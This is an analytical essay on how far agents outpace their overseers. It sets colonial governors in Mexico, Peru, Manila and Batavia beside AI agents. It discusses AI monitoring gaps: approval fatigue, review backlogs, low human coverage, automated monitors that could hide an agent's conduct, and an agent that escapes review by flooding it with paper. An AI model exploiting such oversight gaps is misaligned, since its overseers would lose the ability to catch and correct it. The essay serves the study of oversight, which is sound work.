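# Speed ratios between agents and their overseers, from colonial dispatches to AI agents

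## What the speed ratio measures

An agent is someone or something that acts on behalf of a person or body, called the principal. A crown has governors, a company's directors have managers, and a computer user may now have an AI agent. Most principals keep some check on their agents, but checking takes time. When an objection arrives, the agent has usually moved on to other things, some of which build on the act in question. The speed ratio is the number of decisions that one agent makes before an answer to the first of them can take effect.

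The difficulty is much older than computers. Edmund Burke complained of it to the House of Commons on 22 March 1775, a few weeks before fighting broke out in the American colonies, in *The speech of Edmund Burke, Esq; on moving his resolutions for conciliation*. "Seas roll, and months pass, between the order and the execution," he said. He warned that the lack of a quick explanation on a single point could ruin a whole system of government. He saw no cure, and pointed out that the Ottoman sultan had to govern distant provinces loosely to govern them at all.

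### Terms and formulas

The terms "principal" and "agent" come from economics. Gailmard's *Agents of Empire* applies them to the English crown and its colonies, and traces the trouble between the two to conflicting interests and unequal information. The crown knew little about what a colony could produce or who held power there. Hill's *The Agency Problem of Empire* adds time, describing British governors as far from the Colonial Office in both distance and message time. AI agents now fill the same role as the governors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a large language model inside software that lets it plan a step, act on its surroundings, observe the result and repeat. The overseer is whoever checks the agent's acts for the principal, and is often the principal.

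Two lengths of time make up the ratio. The decision interval, d, is the average time between one agent's consequential decisions. The review cycle, T, is the time from an agent's act until an answering order can take effect on the agent. Dividing the second by the first gives the speed ratio:

R = T / d

T has several parts, and a delay in any of them can make it long. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, models the overseer's work as a control loop of monitoring, deciding and intervening. When the overseer is across an ocean, T also includes the voyages out and back. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes that governments track a "time-to-review-and-patch" inside AI companies. This measure, the nearest published equivalent to T, is the sum of three lags: from an agent's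 act to a monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a remedy. The paper's example is an incident at OpenAI in which an automated monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. T was a little under three hours, most of which passed after the person had begun the review.

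When N agents work at once, the overseer faces all their unanswered decisions together. Those are the outstanding decisions:

outstanding decisions = N × R

Coverage, the last quantity, is the share of an agent's decisions that an overseer actually examines, which can be smaller than the share the overseer approves. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the presence of an overseer does not amount to reliable oversight. They describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) gives the example of two imaginary guards on a coding agent, one that passes five actions a day to a human reviewer and one that passes five hundred. Counted by actions sent for review, the second guard provides a hundred times as much oversight, but by the three-hundredth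 harmless request its reviewer is clicking by habit and lets a malicious action through. This is a thought experiment, and the paper's results come from modelling rather than from observing tired people, but it is a good reason never to measure coverage from a log of approvals.

### An illustrative calculation

The figures below are illustrative. No particular governor or product lies behind them.

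| Agent | d | T | R | N | N × R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governor with one recorded decision a day | 1 day | 18 months | about 550 | 1 | about 550 |
| AI agent with an hourly check | 10 seconds | 1 hour | 360 | 1,000 | 360,000 |
| AI agent with a daily check | 10 seconds | 1 day | 8,640 | 1,000 | 8,640,000 |

The governor has a higher ratio than the AI agent with an hourly check, even though the AI agent decides 8,640 times as often. R rises when answers take longer, as they did with sailing ships, or when decisions come faster, as they do with software. Both can leave an overseer equally far behind.

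R can be the typical number of decisions awaiting review or the peak number, depending on how review works. The governor's letters all take eighteen months, so about 550 decisions are waiting for an answer on any given day. When an hourly check clears everything at once, the number waiting rises from zero to 360 over the hour, then drops back to zero, so 360 is the peak and the average is about 180.

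### Slow answers and unread decisions

If the governor's letters had crossed the ocean instantly, the problem would have disappeared, because one clerk could read an entry a day in perhaps ten minutes. Faster delivery wouldn't help the overseer of the thousand AI agents, whose messages already arrive instantly. That overseer needs more readers. A person who spends ten seconds on each decision can review 360 an hour, so keeping up takes a thousand people working without pause, one for each agent.

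Oversight falls behind in two ways, through delay and through poor coverage. The governor's problem is delay, because answers travel slowly however few the decisions. The problem with AI agents is coverage, because an overseer could answer quickly but has too much to read. A telegraph shortens only the delay, and a larger staff improves only the coverage. Reid and colleagues list oversight that saturates faster than people can step in among the ways systems of many agents can fail. N is the reason coverage suffers most as agents multiply.

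A simple formula shows how coverage gives way. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), a study of AI and the demand for labour, splits checking into a share m that machines can do at any volume and a remainder that needs people. Let V be the human capacity available, G the number of outputs and κ the human effort that each output takes. As long as capacity falls short of the load,

share checked = m + (1 − m) × V / (κG)

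If machines handle a fifth of the checking and there are enough people for half of the rest, the share of work that gets checked is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If output doubles and the staff stays the same, the share drops to 0.4. It can never drop below m, the fraction machines check, so at very large volumes machines do nearly all the checking. The formula describes only capacity, not how often unchecked work is wrong or how the overseer chooses what to check. Checking a well-chosen 40% of the work may be more useful than checking a carelessly chosen 60%.

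A coverage figure means little unless it separates checks by people from checks by machines. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that at the leading AI companies, automated monitors look at most agent activity and people review less than 0.01% of it.

Poor coverage can also turn into delay. An overseer with too much to read may skip some of it, which lowers coverage, or read everything in order, which creates a queue and increases T. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that sets off 5,000 flags at a company whose staff review about 50 a week. Clearing that backlog would take 100 weeks, longer than the governor's eighteen months, even though the flags don't have to cross an ocean. They grant that reviewers could work faster in an emergency, but it is unclear whether they could work fast enough.

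An overseer can also try to avoid falling behind by requiring prior approval, which means checking an act before it takes effect. Later review means checking it afterwards. Under strict prior approval the agent waits for each answer, so d is at least T and R cannot rise above 1. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (2026) argues that later review is not always a substitute, because correcting a misunderstood requirement at the start keeps the mistake out of the resulting design and code. But waiting for human input already takes up about 80% of the time in sessions with Anthropic's Claude models, according to a company figure cited by Pistillo and colleagues. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that people cannot approve every action as chains of actions grow longer. It recommends approval at chosen points,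 depending on how risky and reversible the action is, along with monitoring during the work and review in batches.

The other option is standing instructions, general rules that a principal gives in advance to an agent who cannot ask in time. They cause no delay, but they require the principal to foresee the situation, which is hard for a board of directors half a world away.

### What counts as a decision

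Comparing a governor's speed ratio with a coding agent's is meaningless if declaring war and editing a file each count as one decision.

The speed ratio R depends heavily on what is counted. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, its tool for programming with an AI agent. An AI classifier identified the meaningful decisions in each session and sorted them into planning (what to do, and what counts as done) and execution (which files to change, which commands to run). People made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. The agent took about ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command, for each instruction, and a typical session had around four rounds of instruction and work. A typical session therefore contains roughly forty actions, while the agent makes only a minority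 of the planning decisions. Both counts are arithmetically sound, but counting actions gives a much larger R than counting the agent's planning decisions.

If only one act in a hundred matters for the agent that acts every ten seconds, the interval between consequential decisions is about seventeen minutes, and R under an hourly check falls from 360 to 3.6. The governor's ratio falls in the same way if most of the daily entries concern routine matters such as leave and lamp oil. It is also not obvious which acts matter. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions for risk agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

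Each case below names the act it counts as a decision, such as a council's resolution, an order to a stock exchange or a command that an AI agent runs. It gives T separately, in months or minutes, because a length of time does not depend on what counts as a decision. Where the evidence permits, it also gives a separate count of consequential decisions, meaning those that are irreversible or would do serious harm if wrong. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) limits its argument about human approval of AI-written code to the same kind of decision, and its examples are merging code, deploying it and making a payment. Even with these precautions, the ratios are accurate only to about a factor of ten, so a ratio of 550 is not meaningfully different from one of 360.

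### Wiener's argument from slowness

An agent doesn't need to be clever to outpace its overseer. The mathematician Norbert Wiener made this point about machines in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in 1960. Wiener was willing to suppose that people can eventually understand everything a machine does. But machines already worked far faster than people on a limited range of tasks, so a machine no more intelligent than a person could finish its job long before anyone understood how it had done it, and criticism would come too late to be relevant. Wiener wrote that because people are so slow, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified". His example is a driver who sees a wall but has already hit it by the time he reacts.

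Wiener also distinguished being able to stop a machine from knowing that one should. In ataxia, a disorder of coordination, a patient with sound muscles may fall because the muscles don't signal where the limbs are. An overseer with a working off switch can likewise learn too late that it should have been used. Wiener imagines a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory has almost no intelligence, but its T is six months or more.

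The computer scientist Arthur Samuel replied in the same journal that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he insists that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from rules the programmer laid down. That may have been right about the machines of 1960, but it does not answer the argument about speed. The bottle factory ruins its owner by carrying out the owner's instruction perfectly. Wiener advised anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt to be quite sure of the purpose they put into it. His advice implies that at a high enough speed ratio, the outcome depends entirely on the standing instructions.

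Wiener thought that similar problems arise beyond machines, whenever two controllers on very different time scales act together, "irrespective of which system is the faster". His example is a scientist whose working life is short beside the development of science. He does not mention colonial governors there, and they fit only loosely, because a viceroy thought no faster than the king and the delay came from the ships between them. With both governors and machines, though, the result is a run of acts that nobody can correct in time. Only the cases can show whether the same remedies work for both. Wiener offered analogies and no measurements, and he hedged his famous sentence with "may".

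### The test for a difference in kind

A larger ratio makes oversight harder, but it is less clear whether at some point it becomes a different problem. For each case, the difference counts as one of kind if a method of oversight that worked at a lower ratio fails at a higher one, however much effort the overseer puts into it. If more clerks or quicker ships would have saved the method, at any price, the difference was one of degree.

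By this strict test, the governor unexpectedly seems harder to oversee than the thousand AI agents. On the illustrative figures, the agents pose a problem of degree, because a thousand tireless readers would solve it, provided that ten seconds is enough to understand a decision. A council can require officials in the same building to ask before acting, but no number of clerks will make that rule work across an ocean when the matter cannot wait.

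Romanchuk and Bondar believe that AI agents do cross a threshold. They argue that once decisions arrive fast enough relative to what a person can verify, approval stops working as a check, and reviewers sign off based on signals such as a passed automated test. Their premises include that every decision needs an individual's sign-off and that nobody answers for decisions in batches. They hold that the argument doesn't require measuring where the threshold falls, so it is a prediction that cases can support or contradict, not evidence that the threshold exists. The conclusion no longer follows if somebody is made responsible for a batch or a whole system, as they recommend. Each method of oversight therefore has to be tested separately, because approval of each act might fail at a speed ratio where standing instructions still work.

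Neglect and conflict of interest can also look like a difference in kind. If an overseer never read the letters, we can't tell what reading them would have done. And under the conflict of interest that Gailmard describes, an agent who means to disobey may do so even from the next room. A convincing case therefore needs an overseer who tried, and a comparison at a lower ratio in which the same method worked on agents with similar temptations.

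## Spain's New Laws in Mexico and Peru, 1542-1546

In the 1540s Charles V, Holy Roman Emperor and king of Spain, governed Mexico and Peru by letter. The Council of the Indies drafted his orders and read the reports that came back. Viceroys carried out the orders alongside high courts called audiencias, which also advised them. In 1542 the emperor issued laws that colonists in both places hated. His envoy in Mexico suspended the most hated clauses and wrote to Spain. His viceroy in Peru enforced them, and rebel colonists killed him in battle.

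### Reply times

An exchange of letters between the Council and its officials in America took one to two years, according to Phelan (2018), in *Autoridad y flexibilidad en la burocracia imperial española*, the Spanish translation of a classic 1960 article on the imperial bureaucracy. Travel took up only part of that time. Francisco Tello de Sandoval, the envoy to Mexico, sailed from southern Spain on 3 November 1543, according to Sánchez Bella, in *Ordenanzas del Visitador de la Nueva España, Tello de Sandoval*. He landed on 12 February 1544 and was in Mexico City by 8 March, according to *Que prosigue el gobierno de el primer virrey de esta Nueva España*, a chapter of a chronicle by the Franciscan friar Torquemada. The journey took 126 days, and two of that length make a little over eight months, so even a one-year exchange included several months of waiting for a ship, for the Council or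 for an emperor who was often abroad.

Letters between Manila and Spain crossed the Pacific, Mexico and the Atlantic, and an exchange usually took three to five years. *Los "proto-procuradores" de las Islas Filipinas en la Corte* (Gaudin, 2018) follows some of the earliest letters ship by ship. Miguel López de Legazpi, who led the Spanish conquest of the Philippines, sent his first reports from Cebu on 1 June 1565. A relief ship from Mexico reached him in October 1566, because the authorities there could send help without waiting for Spain. He opened the royal dispatches on 23 June 1570, five years and three weeks after sending his first reports.

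Much of that time passed at court. The first reports crossed the Pacific in four months, and Legazpi's son Melchor was in Madrid with them in 1566, but he obtained nothing until October 1568. By then a sea captain, Juan de la Isla, had arrived with reports from July 1567 and could answer questions in person. Counted from those second reports, the wait was 35 months. Isla's next trip was much faster. He left the Philippines on 31 July 1570, went to court and was back in Manila 22 months later, on 31 May 1572.

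The ships also sailed seasonally. Those that Gaudin lists for 1565 to 1570 left Mexico for the islands between March and May, and left the islands in June or July, so a letter that missed the summer departure could wait most of a year for the next. *L'empire du soleil couchant* (2025), a history of communication between Manila, Mexico City and Madrid, describes officials writing to a precise timetable even though the routes were so uncertain that contact sometimes broke down completely.

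None of these historians counts a governor's decisions, so calculating the speed ratio, R, requires assuming a rate. If a governor made one decision a month that the Council would want to hear about, R would be about 12 to 24 for Mexico and 36 to 60 for Manila.

On 22 December 1544 Tello signed 79 ordinances for Mexico's judges, scribes and constables, to apply at once until the emperor and Council ruled otherwise. Sánchez Bella could not establish whether the Council ever confirmed them, but thinks officials almost certainly went on applying them either way. The Council may therefore never have ruled on 79 decisions signed in a single day. The jurist Antonio de León Pinelo, whom Sánchez Bella quotes, wrote that viceroys' ordinances took effect immediately and that most stayed in force without confirmation.

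### "I obey but do not execute"

Officials in America could also postpone the crown's orders with the formula *obedezco pero no cumplo*, "I obey but do not execute". Phelan explains that this was a legal procedure, which he traces to the Roman principle that a prince cannot will an injustice. The official accepted the king's right to command, but took responsibility for postponing the order until the king knew of local conditions he might have overlooked.

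The power belonged to the principal magistrates, chiefly the viceroys and the audiencias. They could delay an order if carrying it out would cause injustice or serious social conflict, but they had to justify the delay to the Council immediately. The Council could then reissue the order unchanged or amend it along the lines they proposed. If it reissued the order, they could invoke the formula again and hope the matter would be forgotten. An official who used the formula unwisely risked a reprimand, demotion, dismissal or prison.

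In practice, the agent reviewed the principal's order before it took effect, and the principal then reviewed the agent's objection. Wrongly suspending a good order delayed it by at least one review cycle, while wrongly executing a bad one caused harm for at least as long, plus any damage that could not be undone. Whether suspension was the safer mistake therefore depended on which harm was harder to reverse and who suffered it.

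Phelan's main example is a pair of decrees from 24 November 1601 and 26 May 1609, which ordered a sharp reduction in the labour that colonists in Mexico could demand from Indians. An epidemic in 1576-1579 had killed a large part of the Indian population, and the survivors were struggling to grow enough food for everyone else. The viceroys and the audiencia agreed that the Indians needed relief, but they thought the decrees would turn the threat of hunger in the cities into famine. They therefore acknowledged the Crown's authority without carrying out the decrees.

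The Council could check an official's account of local conditions, because judges, treasury officers and bishops also wrote to Spain directly. The crown gave them overlapping powers partly so that they would watch one another. An official leaving his post faced a *residencia*, a public judicial inquiry into his conduct, and the crown could send a *visita*, a secret inspection, at any time. Tello's was a visita, and its records fill nineteen bundles in the archives. But Sánchez Bella cites an estimate of only 60 to 70 visitas in the whole period of Habsburg rule, which ended in 1700. The crown had hardly used them in America before Tello's, so that is about one every two or three years for the entire overseas empire. The Marquis of Montesclaros, viceroy of Peru from 1607 to 1615, compared both kinds of inquiry to gusts of wind in the street that do nothing but raise dust. Phelan points out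 that Montesclaros was himself subject to them, and argues that officials never forgot that an inquiry might come.

Distance only partly explains the discretion these officials had. Phelan borrowed the framework from the economist Andrew Gunder Frank, who had studied Soviet industry. Soviet managers received more orders than they could carry out, often contradictory ones, and chose which to follow according to what their superiors seemed likely to enforce. They had this discretion even though messages from Moscow did not take a year to arrive. Phelan claims that slow letters gave Spanish officials more freedom than the Soviet managers had, but he presents this as a working hypothesis and offers little new data for it.

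### One order, two agents

Charles V issued the New Laws in Barcelona on 20 November 1542. They targeted the encomienda, a grant that entitled a colonist to tribute from a group of Indians and in practice to their labour. The most disputed clause ended the inheritance of these grants, so that they would gradually revert to the crown. The text, *Leyes y ordenanzas nuevamente hechas por S. M*, also forbids any new enslavement of Indians for any cause, including war or rebellion. It orders the audiencias to free existing slaves whose holders cannot prove title, and to cut oversized grants even if their holders appeal. The emperor had political as well as humane motives. The Internet Modern History Sourcebook's *The New Laws of the Indies, 1542*, an English edition, describes a conflict between colonists who wanted a feudal society and a crown that wanted to keep power in its own hands.

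The laws, which allowed no delay on the grants, also shortened the review of lawsuits. To spare litigants the time and expense of going to Spain, they made the audiencias' judgments final in civil cases worth less than 10,000 gold pesos. Above that sum a party could appeal to the king, but only within a year, and the judgment took effect in the meantime if the winner gave security.

| Date | Event | Months since the laws |
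|---|---|---|
| 20 November 1542 | Charles V issues the laws | 0 |
| 3 November 1543 | Tello sails for Mexico | 11 |
| 28 March 1544 | Tello proclaims the laws in Mexico City | 16 |
| 15 May 1544 | Núñez Vela takes office in Peru | 18 |
| 1545 | Charles V revokes the main clause | 25 to 37 |
| 18 January 1546 | Núñez Vela dies in battle | 38 |

Letters from Spain had warned the colonists in Mexico about the laws, and they took their objections to Tello as soon as he arrived. He presented the laws to the viceroy, Antonio de Mendoza, and the judges on 13 March 1544 but delayed the public proclamation until 28 March. Torquemada describes an uproar that nearly cost Spain the colony. Tello, Mendoza and the audiencia then agreed to leave some clauses unenforced for the time being and to introduce the changes gradually. They sent the heads of the Dominican, Franciscan and Augustinian orders in Mexico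 to put the colonists' case to the emperor.

The emperor was not in Spain when the friars arrived. The Franciscan fell ill in Seville, and the other two followed Charles to Flanders and then into Germany, dressed as laymen to pass through Protestant territory. They found him at Regensburg, and he signed what they asked for. In 1545 he withdrew the clause that would have ended the encomienda, along with one that barred lawsuits over Indians, and in 1546 he told Mendoza to distribute Indians among the colonists again. Torquemada gives no date for the friars' audience, so it is hard to tell how much they contributed to the revocation. Sánchez Bella attributes the revocation to pressure from Tello himself and many other people.

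Sánchez Bella gives only the year of the revocation, so it came between 9 and 21 months after Tello's proclamation. Adding about four months for the news to travel to Mexico City gives a review cycle of 13 to 25 months, close to Phelan's one to two years.

The New Laws created the post of viceroy of Peru, and its first holder, Blasco Núñez Vela, set about enforcing them. Gonzalo Pizarro, whose brother Francisco had led the conquest of Peru, headed the resistance and claimed the government for himself. The viceroy's opponents put him on a ship to Panama in chains, but he got free and returned. Pizarro's side defeated and killed him at Iñaquito, near Quito, on 18 January 1546, twenty months after Núñez Vela took office. The crown did not defeat Pizarro until 9 April 1548, almost four years after the viceroy took office.

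By the time of the battle, the emperor had withdrawn the clause that did most to provoke the revolt, but news of this probably could not have saved the viceroy. If the emperor withdrew it after mid-September 1545, the news could not have reached the viceroy in time even at the pace of Tello's journey to Mexico, which was closer than Peru. If he withdrew it earlier, Pizarro would already have been in arms and wanting to rule when the news arrived.

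If only choices that could lose Spain a province count as decisions, Tello and Mendoza made one, to suspend the clauses. Núñez Vela made at least three: to enforce the clauses, to return after his expulsion, and to fight. He made all of them without receiving an answer from Spain about the first.

Tello's suspension of the laws explains at most part of the difference in outcome between Mexico and Peru. Mendoza had governed Mexico for about nine years by 1544 and knew the colonists. Núñez Vela was new to Peru, where rival conquerors had been fighting one another and assassins had killed Francisco Pizarro in 1541. Tello also had a seat on the Council of the Indies, which he had demanded as a condition of going. His rank let him suspend a law with less risk to his career than an ordinary official would have faced, and he could judge the colonists' mood for himself. Still, the same order proved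 survivable under one agent and disastrous under another, and the emperor could not intervene in either case before the outcome was largely settled.

### When orders go stale

A long review cycle also makes the principal's orders out of date, because they don't reflect anything that happened after the agent wrote the report they are based on. When Legazpi opened his dispatches in June 1570, the newest reports used to write them were almost three years old.

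An agent who follows an old order to the letter does what the principal wanted when it was written. Phelan observes that a successful official had to work out what his superiors really wanted, which their written instructions often failed to express. The Council made this harder by sending uniform orders across the empire, sometimes treating the Philippines like Mexico. If the review cycle had been weeks, an official could have asked what the Council wanted, but it was one to two years, so he had to guess. Núñez Vela's literal obedience did the crown more harm than Tello's discretion.

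An order can become outdated because the facts have changed or because the principal has changed his mind, and the New Laws are mainly an example of the second. The condition of the Indians had not improved between 1542 and 1545. The colonists' anger was not a complete surprise either, since Sánchez Bella writes that people in Spain had expected strong hostility before Tello sailed. The emperor learned how much resistance he would have to overcome, and he gave way. Suspending the laws in Mexico may have prevented a war, but that doesn't show that local officials understood better than the emperor what justice required. The case for local knowledge is stronger for the decrees of 1601 and 1609, because there the officials predicted a specific harm, famine in the cities. They suspended the decrees, so nobody found out whether they were right.

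### Who paid for the delay

Most of the harm from suspending the New Laws fell on the people they were meant to protect. Torquemada mentions rich men in Mexico whose whole fortune was in Indian slaves. Under the agreement between Tello, Mendoza and the audiencia, slavery was to end as the existing slaves died. A slave whose owner had no valid title could therefore die in captivity instead of being freed by a court. In 1545 a six-month epidemic killed Indians across most of the country. The suspension did not cause the epidemic, but no later answer from Spain could help the slaves who died in it.

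The formula assumed that a properly informed king would do no wrong, so the outcome depended on who informed him. Phelan notes that wealthy and educated colonists often wrote to the Council directly. The friars who crossed Europe to find Charles V were respected for their learning, and Torquemada credits them with seeking the good of the whole country, but they went to secure a living for the conquerors. No Indian delegation travelled with them. Phelan calls the gap between law and practice a necessary part of the system because it let officials adapt while the crown kept overall control. His account explains fairly well how Spain held its empire together, but it poorly describes what the arrangement was like for the people it harmed.

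Sánchez Bella judges the results more favourably. Tello suspended only the most radical clauses, and in 1545 he was still sending an official round the provinces to proclaim the laws. Many of their aims were achieved over the following years, and Sánchez Bella credits government policy and the persistence of the friars. Polo de Ondegardo, a jurist in Peru, wrote that everything sensible in the ordinances had come about with time, even though the emperor had revoked them. But when the crown ordered deep cuts in Indian labour in 1601, almost sixty years after the New Laws, its officials in Mexico suspended that order too.

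## The Dutch East India Company and its governors in Batavia

Spanish officials in Mexico and Manila had to wait for answers from Spain. The Dutch East India Company, which held the Dutch monopoly on trade in Asia from 1602, tried to spare its officials much of that wait by placing an overseer in Asia. A governor-general and council in Batavia, now Jakarta, supervised the other trading posts and reported to the directors in the Netherlands. The posts got quicker answers, but the directors still needed well over a year to correct Batavia, where the governor-general commanded ships and soldiers.

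### From the directors to the trading posts

The governing board, the Gentlemen XVII, had seventeen members from the company's six regional chambers, including eight from Amsterdam and four from Zeeland. The governor-general and council were the board's agents and the principals of every post in Asia. *Communication, administration and secrecy*, part of a study of the company's wars, finds no single place where policy originated. In its account, the directors formally had the last word, but in practice the balance shifted with the political situation in Asia and the character of the governor-general.

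*An unbelievable amount of paper* (Vriend, 2012) describes Batavia as the most important node in the company's network in 1736, when every post had to keep the government there informed. Batavia condensed the posts' reports into a general letter to the directors, who usually replied to Batavia and left it to pass on their instructions. An index of the directors' outgoing letters for 1737 to 1750 has 5,777 entries, of which 5,333 concern letters to Batavia, 35 letters to Ceylon and 16 letters to Bengal. The directors sent no letters to the post at Canton in those years.

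The councillors in Batavia were closer to the business and also knew it well. Most had served in several posts before their promotion, and *India and the Indonesian Archipelago from the Generale Missiven der VOC* (2011) ranks them as the best-informed body on Asian affairs in Asia or Europe (VOC is the company's Dutch abbreviation).

### How long an answer took

In the eighteenth century the voyage from the Netherlands to Batavia took 245 days on average and the voyage home 237, so an exchange of letters spent about sixteen months at sea. Voyage times had been similar a century earlier. Fassotte's Leiden master's thesis, *Information Management Across a Dispersed Geography* (2022), which is based on the company's letters, follows one exchange. Batavia wrote in December 1645, the directors answered on 16 August 1646, and Batavia replied on 14 April 1647, sixteen months after its first letter.

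Sixteen months was close to the best case. Ships left the Netherlands nearly all year round, but the fleets home sailed only between late November and February. The *Introduction* to the company's decision-making in the same study of its wars shows that the directors arranged their meetings around these fleets. If the governor-general acted in February, just after the last ship had left, his report waited until December and T grew to about 26 months. Batavia could sometimes send urgent news in code on English ships. On 22 April 1662 it sent its own ship out of season to report the loss of Fort Zeelandia on Taiwan. The directors held an emergency meeting that December and spent two weeks on the matter.

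The trading posts that reported to Batavia had a shorter wait for replies. Arent Barentsz, the director at Surat in north-west India, wrote to Batavia on 16 February 1647, and Batavia answered on 7 August. He was writing back by 19 December at the latest, so T was between six and ten months. The table compares this with the other routes a question from Surat could take. Assuming one reportable decision a month, as for the Spanish governors, R equals T in months.

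| Route | T in months | R |
|---|---|---|
| Surat to Batavia and back | 6 to 10 | 6 to 10 |
| Surat to the directors and back, without Batavia | about 17 | about 17 |
| Batavia to the directors and back | 16 to 26 | 16 to 26 |
| Surat to the directors and back, through Batavia | about 29 | about 29 |

The second row is hypothetical, because the directors sent no letters to Surat in these years. Barentsz wrote to them, however, and they drew on his letter of 26 January 1647 in a letter they sent to Batavia that October. Those nine months, plus eight for a voyage back, make 17. The last row assumes that Batavia held a February question from Surat until its December letter home, waited 16 months for the reply and then forwarded it.

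Batavia therefore roughly halved the ratio for anything it could settle itself, which was most business, and made it worse for anything it had to refer upwards. In February 1647 Barentsz complained that drought had made indigo, a blue dye, more expensive and lower in quality. Batavia explained in August that a new supply from the Caribbean was lowering the price in Europe, and enclosed the 1646 auction prices so that he could work out what was still worth buying. In 1648 his stand-in, Joost Diericq, stopped buying indigo because it cost too much. The auction figures were up to two years old by then, but the trend they showed had not reversed.

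### The blockade of Surat

Batavia's judgment was less helpful in 1648, when it ordered a blockade that the directors had forbidden. One cause was Daniël van Massouw, a junior ship's medic awaiting trial who converted to Islam and gained the protection of the governor of Gujarat, the Mughal province that included Surat. Barentsz wrote to Batavia that only force would get van Massouw back. Barentsz told the directors he had meant it as a figure of speech, but the governor-general, Cornelis van der Lijn, took it seriously. Van der Lijn had other grievances, including competition from Muslim merchants, and in 1648 a mob stormed the company's post at Surat.

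In October 1647 the directors wrote that Batavia must on no account block the port of Surat without their consent. At the usual pace, the letter would have arrived around June 1648. On 6 August Van der Lijn and his council ordered Barentsz to take a fleet to Surat, blockade it and disrupt Muslim shipping. Barentsz was there by 22 November but did not carry out the order. The directors knew nothing of this in March 1649, when they wrote again to forbid a war. They were reacting to a letter Barentsz had sent fourteen months earlier, and he was already back in Batavia when they wrote.

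Van der Lijn's council answered in December 1649 that the directors were treating its members like children. It wrote that if the directors wanted such close obedience, they might as well dissolve the government in Batavia and appoint yes-men. In April 1650 the directors accepted the resignation Van der Lijn had already offered and added that his disobedience made him unfit for the post. Van der Lijn went home rich, and his successor was signing letters by 10 December 1650, 28 months after the blockade order.

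The directors' ban had probably reached Batavia in time, so Batavia knew what they wanted, but the penalty came too late to matter. A standing instruction restrains an agent who expects to be punished for breaking it, and Van der Lijn evidently did not expect punishment or did not mind it. If Barentsz had obeyed Batavia, the directors would have learned of the war long after it began. Barentsz, whose speed ratio was relatively low, prevented the war by ignoring his immediate overseer. He also wanted to go home after more than twenty years in the company's service, so his refusal is poor evidence that he put the directors' wishes first.

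The directors did gain from hearing from Barentsz as well as Batavia. From his letters they learned what Van der Lijn was considering before he acted, much as the Council of the Indies used letters from judges and bishops to check on a viceroy. A local overseer that is also the only source of information can hide its own conduct, and the same risk applies to automated overseers of AI agents.

### Too much to read

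By 1649 the directors were receiving too many papers from Asia to handle in their meetings, so they set up a committee in The Hague to read them. It compared each post's letters with instructions the directors had sent two years before, then drafted replies. Coverage was still patchy. Carel Koenad ran the Persian post at Gamron, now Bandar Abbas, in the 1730s. According to Vriend, he sent the directors 896 pages in one batch, badly written and in no clear order, with the important business buried in the annexes. The directors admitted in September 1738 that they had only scanned his papers. They suspected he might be making them confusing on purpose.

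Batavia wrote to Koenad about his letters in October of 1736, 1737 and 1738, and asked him to arrange them in chapters as other posts did. Here the overseer was much nearer and knew what was wrong, but still could not get a readable letter from him. An agent can lower coverage by writing too much as well as by writing too little, and if the directors' suspicion was right, Koenad escaped review this way without concealing anything.

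### Adams on the decay of control

The directors' control over the company's servants in Asia weakened in the eighteenth century, although the distance had not changed. In *Principals and Agents, Colonialists and Company Men* (*American Sociological Review*, 1996), the sociologist Julia Adams attributes this to the growth of English trade, which gave Dutch servants options outside their own company.

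One of those options was sending money home through the English. An official who had made an illicit fortune in Asia still had to get it to Europe. Erikson and Bearman (2006), in *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade*, report that Adams documents how the English East India Company multiplied employees' routes for sending money home, and that the Dutch company's controls broke down as a result. In the 1640s the Dutch directors could tell that something was wrong from the sums their servants were sending home through bills of exchange, which are written orders to pay money in another place. Once a servant could use English channels, the directors would have lost both that clue and a means of stopping him.

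Servants could also desert, which weakened the threat of dismissal. As Fassotte summarises the argument, a servant who broke the rules could move to a rival network, either a local ruler's or the English company's, where the Dutch company could not easily punish him. Adams thought this mattered most in the eighteenth century, when the English had become strong enough to offer a serious alternative way back to Europe.

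Adams also argued that the company's structure exposed it to this kind of trouble, because a principal who gives a distant agent military or political power risks creating a rival principal. Fassotte applies this argument to Van der Lijn, and the blockade fits it well. It is separate from the argument about English trade, since Van der Lijn defied the directors without English help.

The word "decay" is also hard to square with the 1640s. In 1646 the directors were already calling private trade a cancer that could bring down the company, and complaining that a whole shipload of private goods had come home. Pieter Sterthemius, a merchant who reported to Barentsz, later sent home more than 50,000 guilders, which was over twenty years of a director's pay at 200 guilders a month. Van Massouw found shelter with a Mughal governor, and another deserter, Dirk Jaarsvelt, with the governor of Mocha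 in Arabia. These cases support Adams on how outside protection weakens control, but they suggest that agents could already find such protection before the English added to it. Fassotte leans towards the view that the company never controlled its agents cheaply or well, and could afford the losses because its monopolies were so profitable. If so, the decay in the eighteenth century was partly a fall in the profits that had covered those losses.

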